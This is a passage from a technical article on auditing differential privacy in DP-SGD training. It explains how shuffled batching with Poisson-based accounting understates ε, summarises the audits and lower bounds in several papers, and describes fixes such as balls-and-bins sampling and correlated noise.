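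A developer can avoid this error by fixing q and the divisor as constants before training. If the divisor differs slightly from the real average batch size, the only effect is a slightly different learning rate. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries either require the user to state the dataset size or estimate it with noise and count the estimate against the privacy budget.

Tudor Cebere reported the problem to Opacus's maintainers in a public bug report before either paper appeared. On a small dataset, the accountant gave an ε of about 1.2 and an audit found about 2.5, while on large datasets the two agreed. But the example with 140,199 records shows that the problem can occur on large datasets too. In February 2026, Cebere and colleagues wrote that the issue was still unpatched after more than two years. Neither paper reports a reply from the maintainers.

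### What a low result means

An audit that fails to refute a guarantee does not show that the guarantee holds. Its confidence level accounts for chance variation in the counts, but not for the possibility that another canary or a better attack would have succeeded. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that users can then be assured, at the chosen confidence level, that the program meets the guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the canary in their own test had gone undetected, that would not have confirmed the model's privacy. A low audited ε also does not mean that a model memorises little, since the two were hardly related in the GPT-2 experiments described earlier.

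The audited and proved values can also be far apart, as with Modi and colleagues' outlier filter, described earlier. This is partly because auditors use mislabelled or strange images as canaries. These images are easy to detect because they are outliers, so a filter that removes outliers also removes them. The filter does protect real records that look like canaries, but the audit is weaker evidence of protection for records that pass the filter.

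Anticipating this objection, the team designed canaries to get past the filter, and these also gave a lower audited ε with the filter than without it. The team checked whether removing the outliers made other records easier to detect, and found no exposure comparable to that of a canary in ordinary DP-SGD. The main results assume an attacker who can plant an image and see the finished model but can't choose gradients or watch training. A developer can often enforce those limits by computing all the gradients in-house and not publishing intermediate versions of the model. If an intermediate version leaks, the audited ε no longer applies, but the proved ε still does.

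## What happens when batches are shuffled but the budget assumes random sampling?

If training code shuffles the data while the privacy accountant assumes Poisson sampling, the reported ε can be several times too small. In one case that researchers have worked out almost exactly, a run with a reported ε of 1.96 has a true ε of about 11. For most shuffled runs, researchers can so far only bound the true ε.

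### Two ways of drawing a batch

Most training code shuffles the dataset at the start of each epoch and cuts it into equal batches, so every record appears once per epoch. The program then reads the data in order, and the batch size stays fixed, which matters because some compilers recompile the whole computation when it changes. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size and needs random access to the full dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory.

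Privacy accountants assume Poisson sampling because it makes the steps independent. Whether a record is in batch 7 doesn't affect whether it is in batch 8, so the accountant can compute the privacy loss of one step and add it up over T steps. Under shuffling, a record in batch 7 cannot also be in batch 8 of the same epoch, so that calculation no longer applies. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that they permuted the examples for efficiency but assumed independent draws for ease of analysis. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common but inaccurate.

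### How a shuffled batch gives a record away

Suppose an epoch has four batches of 100 records each, with C = 1 and σ = 0.5, and an attacker wants to know whether one record, the target, is real or a blank with zero gradient. This is the zero-out relation, which researchers use here because removing a record would leave the batches uneven. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) built the worst case they could find, in which the target's gradient is +1 and every other record's is −1.

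Before noise, a batch without the target sums to −100. The target's batch has room for only 99 other records, so it sums to −98 if the target is real and −99 if it is blank. Adding 100 to every sum gives the attacker this picture when the target falls in batch 3:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target is real | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Target is blank | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

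The attacker does not know which batch holds the target, and each sum carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker can still take the largest of the four noisy sums and answer "real" if it exceeds 1.5. This rule is right about 84% of the time, the same as for an attacker who knows the batch, so the shuffle hides almost nothing.

The weakness of shuffling is its fixed batch size. The target takes a place that another record would have filled, so the other records reveal its position even when the target is blank. Under Poisson sampling, the target displaces no other record, so the rest of the batch gives no information about its position.

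With more batches, noise is more likely to produce a large sum by chance, so the attacker needs a higher threshold. For an epoch of 10,000 batches at the same σ, a threshold of 2.5 flags 16% of real targets and 0.42% of blank ones. Poisson accounting gives this run an ε of less than 1.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which would limit the attacker to flagging 3.0% of real targets at that false positive rate.

### Reported and true ε

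Raising the threshold to about 4.25 gives a lower limit on the true ε. The largest sum exceeds it 3.4 times in a million when the target is real and about four times in 100 billion when it is blank. After subtracting δ, the first probability is about 60,000 times the second, so ε is at least 10.99. Shuffling is at least as private as processing the data in a fixed order, and the exact formula for fixed-order processing therefore gives an upper limit. The table gives both limits for one epoch of 10,000 batches at δ = 10⁻⁶.

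| σ | ε reported with Poisson accounting | Lower limit on ε, shuffled | Upper limit on ε, from a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | 10.994 | 10.997 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | 0.26 | about 3.6 |

Shuffling may have a large effect at σ = 1.3, but the range is too wide to say how large. The error also extends beyond rare outcomes. At σ = 0.4, Poisson accounting gives a δ of about 10⁻⁵ for ε = 4, but Chua and colleagues show that the shuffled run needs a δ of at least 0.226 for the same ε.

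At very large ε, Poisson sampling has a higher δ than even a fixed order, because it can draw the same record into many batches, which shuffling never does within an epoch. This does not happen at the budgets developers normally quote, so reports that assume Poisson sampling for shuffled batches cannot be assumed to overstate the privacy loss.

#### Several epochs

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the lower bounds on ε to longer runs. If the program shuffles once and keeps that order, the target example is in the same batch every epoch. The attacker can average that batch's noisy sums over E epochs, so the run leaks at least as much as one epoch with noise multiplier σ/√E. At σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, four epochs of 10,000 batches each have an ε of at least 10.99, while the central limit formula for Poisson sampling gives roughly 0.1.

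When batches are reshuffled every epoch, an attacker has to search for the target again in each one. The lower limit on leakage then has no simple formula, so the team sorted each epoch's largest sum into narrow bins, which gives a simpler mechanism that leaks no more than the real one, and ran a numerical accountant on that mechanism. In runs of one and five epochs, shuffling still needed considerably more noise than Poisson sampling for the same budget.

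All these figures are lower limits, because nobody has proved that the example with opposite gradients is the worst possible. General theorems about shuffling provide upper limits, but when the team applied one to its settings, the resulting limit was no better than the fixed-order figure for batches of 2,048 or more.

### What audits of shuffled training found

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap appears in attacks on actual training. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the older LeNet on Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts and trousers, and a fully connected network on Purchase-100, a table of shopping records. Each dataset had 10,000 records.

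Every attacker in the study sees the noisy gradient of each step and chooses the target's gradient. The three kinds of attacker differ in how many other gradients they control:

- The natural attacker controls no others.
- The partially informed attacker also sets the last gradient in every batch that lacks the target, pointing it the opposite way.
- The worst-case attacker sets every gradient, which reproduces the example above and leaves no real model to train.

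For each run, the attacker calculates how much more likely the whole sequence of outputs is with the target than without it, averaging over the batches that might contain the target. The results below are for batches of 100 on the clothing pictures.

| Reported ε | Audited ε, partially informed attacker | Audited ε, worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

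The natural attacker's audited ε stayed below the reported one in every setting. The violation therefore depends on someone steering other records' gradients. An ordinary record among ordinary data may be in much less danger than the table implies, but a privacy budget is supposed to hold in both situations. Larger batches also shrank the gap between the audited and reported ε. With 1,000 records per batch and a reported ε of 1, the partially informed attacker reached only 0.96, though Annamalai and colleagues suspect that more training runs would have exposed a gap there too.

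They also took 101 combinations of settings from two earlier studies, one on image classification by De and others and one on language models by Li and others. De and others disclose that they shuffled but reported Poisson guarantees. Li and others do not mention shuffling, but their code uses PyTorch's ordinary data loader, which shuffles. Two thirds of the combinations had a substantial gap. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

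| Dataset | σ | Epochs | Reported ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These audits simulated the worst-case attacker at the published settings, without retraining the models. They show that the reported budgets do not hold as guarantees, but they provide little evidence about what the released models reveal. The figures may also be slightly high because the team chose the attack's threshold on the same data it used to measure success, as is common practice.

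#### Shuffling done badly

Some programs shuffle only partly. TensorFlow's shuffling function, for example, holds a buffer of records and draws from it at random, so with a small buffer, early records stay near the start. Other programs cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, which keeps the same records together for the whole run. An attacker who controls the other records in a record's batch can make that record's batch stand out from the others.

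Annamalai and colleagues audited the partial version on the network trained on the purchase data, using batches of 100 and shuffling 1,000 records at a time. They audited the batches-first version by simulating the worst-case attacker, without training a model. The full-shuffle column includes results from both audits.

| Reported ε | Full shuffle | Partial shuffle | Batches first, then shuffle |
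|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

The audited ε reached about six times the reported ε with partial shuffling and ten times with batching before shuffling. A search of public GitHub code found about 290 files that batch before shuffling and 10,800 that shuffle first. These files were for non-private training, so the search shows how easily the mistake could spread to private code but doesn't measure how often it has.

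### A floor under the noise

The numerical limits above have to be recalculated for every run. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) derive a limit that depends only on M, the number of steps in an epoch. Their attacker is weaker than the one in the four-batch example in that it ignores anything the other records reveal about the target's position. The attacker runs the membership test described earlier on every step and gets M scores. If the target is blank, all the scores are pure noise, but if the target is real, one of them has a mean of 1.

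Suppose the attacker answers "real" when the largest score exceeds 1. The target's own score passes that mark half the time. For a false alarm, at least one of M pure-noise scores has to pass it, and when σ = 1/√(2 ln M) the chance of that is at most 1/√(4π ln M). So either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the trade-off curve lies, at its furthest point, at least

(1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

from the straight line that represents random guessing. For M = 1,000, the threshold is σ = 0.27 and the distance is 0.32, out of a possible 0.71. With less noise than that, an attacker who lowers the mark slightly can hold both error rates to about 28%. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows. It is 0.24 for 5,000 steps and still 0.17 for 23 million.

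Noise above the threshold does not guarantee that a run is private. For 10,000 steps the threshold is 0.23, and the run with σ = 0.5 has more than twice that much noise, yet its ε is about 11. Every run in the table of published settings is above its threshold, so the theorem excludes few settings that developers of private models actually use. At the threshold, the theorem by itself implies only that ε is at least about 1, but the actual ε is far higher. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, Ertan and van Dijk used the shuffling calculations described above and got an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25.

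They also argue that even this much noise ruins accuracy. With noise at the threshold, an image classifier trained for 25 epochs with batches of 128 reached 43% accuracy, against 82% without noise. The drop would probably have been smaller if they had retuned the learning rate and other optimiser settings, which they chose for training without noise. With batches of 512, accuracy was 62%, against 80% without noise.

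#### Several epochs and Poisson sampling

The theorem covers one epoch. It also applies to longer runs, because an attacker can ignore everything after the first epoch, but it does not show how much more noise the extra epochs require. If the program uses the same order in all E epochs, an attacker can average the scores across them, which raises the threshold by a factor of √E, to 1.35 for 25 epochs of 1,000 steps. Ertan and van Dijk leave open the case where the data is reshuffled every epoch.

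The same threshold holds for Poisson sampling with q = 1/M, but the distance is smaller, so the limit is weaker. The record has a 37% chance of never entering a batch, in which case the attacker can only guess. Otherwise the attacker does at least as well as against shuffling, so the distance is at least 63% of its value under shuffling. At M = 1,000, this corresponds to error rates of about 36% each.

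### Repairing the mismatch

A developer who has already finished a shuffled run can report the fixed-order guarantee, which is always valid under the zero-out relation. It treats each epoch as one full-batch step, so the run has μ = √E/σ. The resulting ε is much larger. For the MNLI run in the table above, it is about 87 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with the reported 3.00. The true value lies between the audited 12.73 and 87, so the reported ε is too low.

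#### Poisson sampling with a size limit

Chua and colleagues show in *Scalable DP-SGD* that real Poisson sampling is feasible on datasets too large for memory. Their method, which Google also used for VaultGemma, works on many machines at once:

1. For each record, draw the list of batches it will join. The gaps between those batches follow a geometric distribution, so the program can jump from one to the next without tossing a coin for every batch.
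2. Group the records by batch number.
3. If a batch has more than B records, keep a random B of them.
4. If it has fewer, fill the gap with dummy records that have zero weight in the loss.

Every batch now has exactly B places, which suits the hardware. Step 3 departs slightly from Poisson sampling and adds T·(1 + e^ε)·Ψ to δ, where Ψ is the chance that a batch overflows. The team set B high enough to keep this addition to a hundred-thousandth of δ. This took 1,328 places for an expected batch of 1,024, which is 30% more computation, but only 3% more for an expected batch of 65,536.

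Chua and colleagues tested the method on 46 million advertising records, predicting whether people would click. At the same σ, Poisson sampling and shuffling gave similar accuracy. When each method used the noise its own accounting required, Poisson sampling was more accurate at small ε, even though the shuffled runs had an unfair advantage because they used only a lower bound on the noise they needed. Shuffling was slightly better at large ε. Without privacy, Poisson sampling did worse, probably because it leaves about 37% of the records unused in a run that averages one epoch.

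#### Assigning each record to a random batch

Balls-and-bins sampling, like shuffling, uses each record once per epoch, but it assigns each record to one of the epoch's T batches at random, independently of the others. Batch sizes vary, and knowing which batches the other records are in no longer reveals the target's batch. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* that it is at least as private as shuffling at every ε, and more private than Poisson sampling once ε is large enough. A program that already shuffles needs little new code because it can split the shuffled data into batches of random sizes, though it still needs a batch size limit and padding.

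If x₁ to x_T are the attacker's scores over one epoch, the privacy loss is

log(Σₜ e^(xₜ/σ²)) − log T − 1/(2σ²).

For the run with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, this gives an ε of about 1.9, close to the Poisson figure and far below the figure of 11 for shuffling.

The accounting is harder because every score enters the same logarithm, so the loss does not split into a sum over steps. Chua and colleagues estimated δ by simulation, concentrating on the rare outcomes that matter and drawing only a few of the largest scores instead of all T. This gives an upper bound on δ that holds with high probability but is too loose to be useful when δ is below about 10⁻⁷.

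Random allocation generalises the idea by assigning each record to k of the run's steps. Several accountants handle it without simulation. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) gives one based on Rényi divergence, which also speeds up the calculation for ordinary DP-SGD. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) uses fast Fourier transforms, and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) bounds the full trade-off curve from both sides. Ertan and van Dijk's lower bound on σ also applies here, because when each record appears once per epoch, the attacker faces the test they analyse.

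#### Correlated noise

DP-FTRL, the method behind Google's keyboard models, can avoid this problem by not counting any privacy benefit from random sampling. It instead reduces noise through the partial cancellation described earlier. If each step adds independent noise with standard deviation 1, the noise in the running total of the gradients has standard deviation 10 after 100 steps. If each step also subtracts half of the noise drawn for the previous step, that figure falls to about 5.1.

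The attacker can exploit the correlation by combining neighbouring outputs, so all the noise must be multiplied by 1/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.15, to keep the same guarantee. That still leaves 5.9 instead of 10. The factor assumes that a record appears once, or in steps far enough apart that its contributions barely overlap.

Correlated noise has to make up for the lost benefit of random sampling. Over one epoch of 10,000 steps, reaching ε = 1.96 takes σ = 2.3 without random sampling, compared with 0.5 with it. In their 2024 work on a single epoch, Chua and colleagues suggest that correlated noise may still beat shuffled DP-SGD once developers account for shuffling correctly. Choquette-Choo and others have also combined correlated noise with balls-and-bins batches, and the accountant in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* covers that combination.

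#### What the libraries do

Opacus uses Poisson sampling by default, but users can switch to shuffling. TensorFlow Privacy leaves batching to the user's data pipeline, and its privacy statement includes a note that the usual ε assumes Poisson sampling. In 2024, Chua and colleagues listed JAX Privacy among the libraries whose implementations relied on shuffling, though Ertan and van Dijk have since used it for both kinds of batch. With any of these libraries, an accountant that receives only σ, q, T and δ cannot detect shuffling, so the developer has to check the code that builds the batches.
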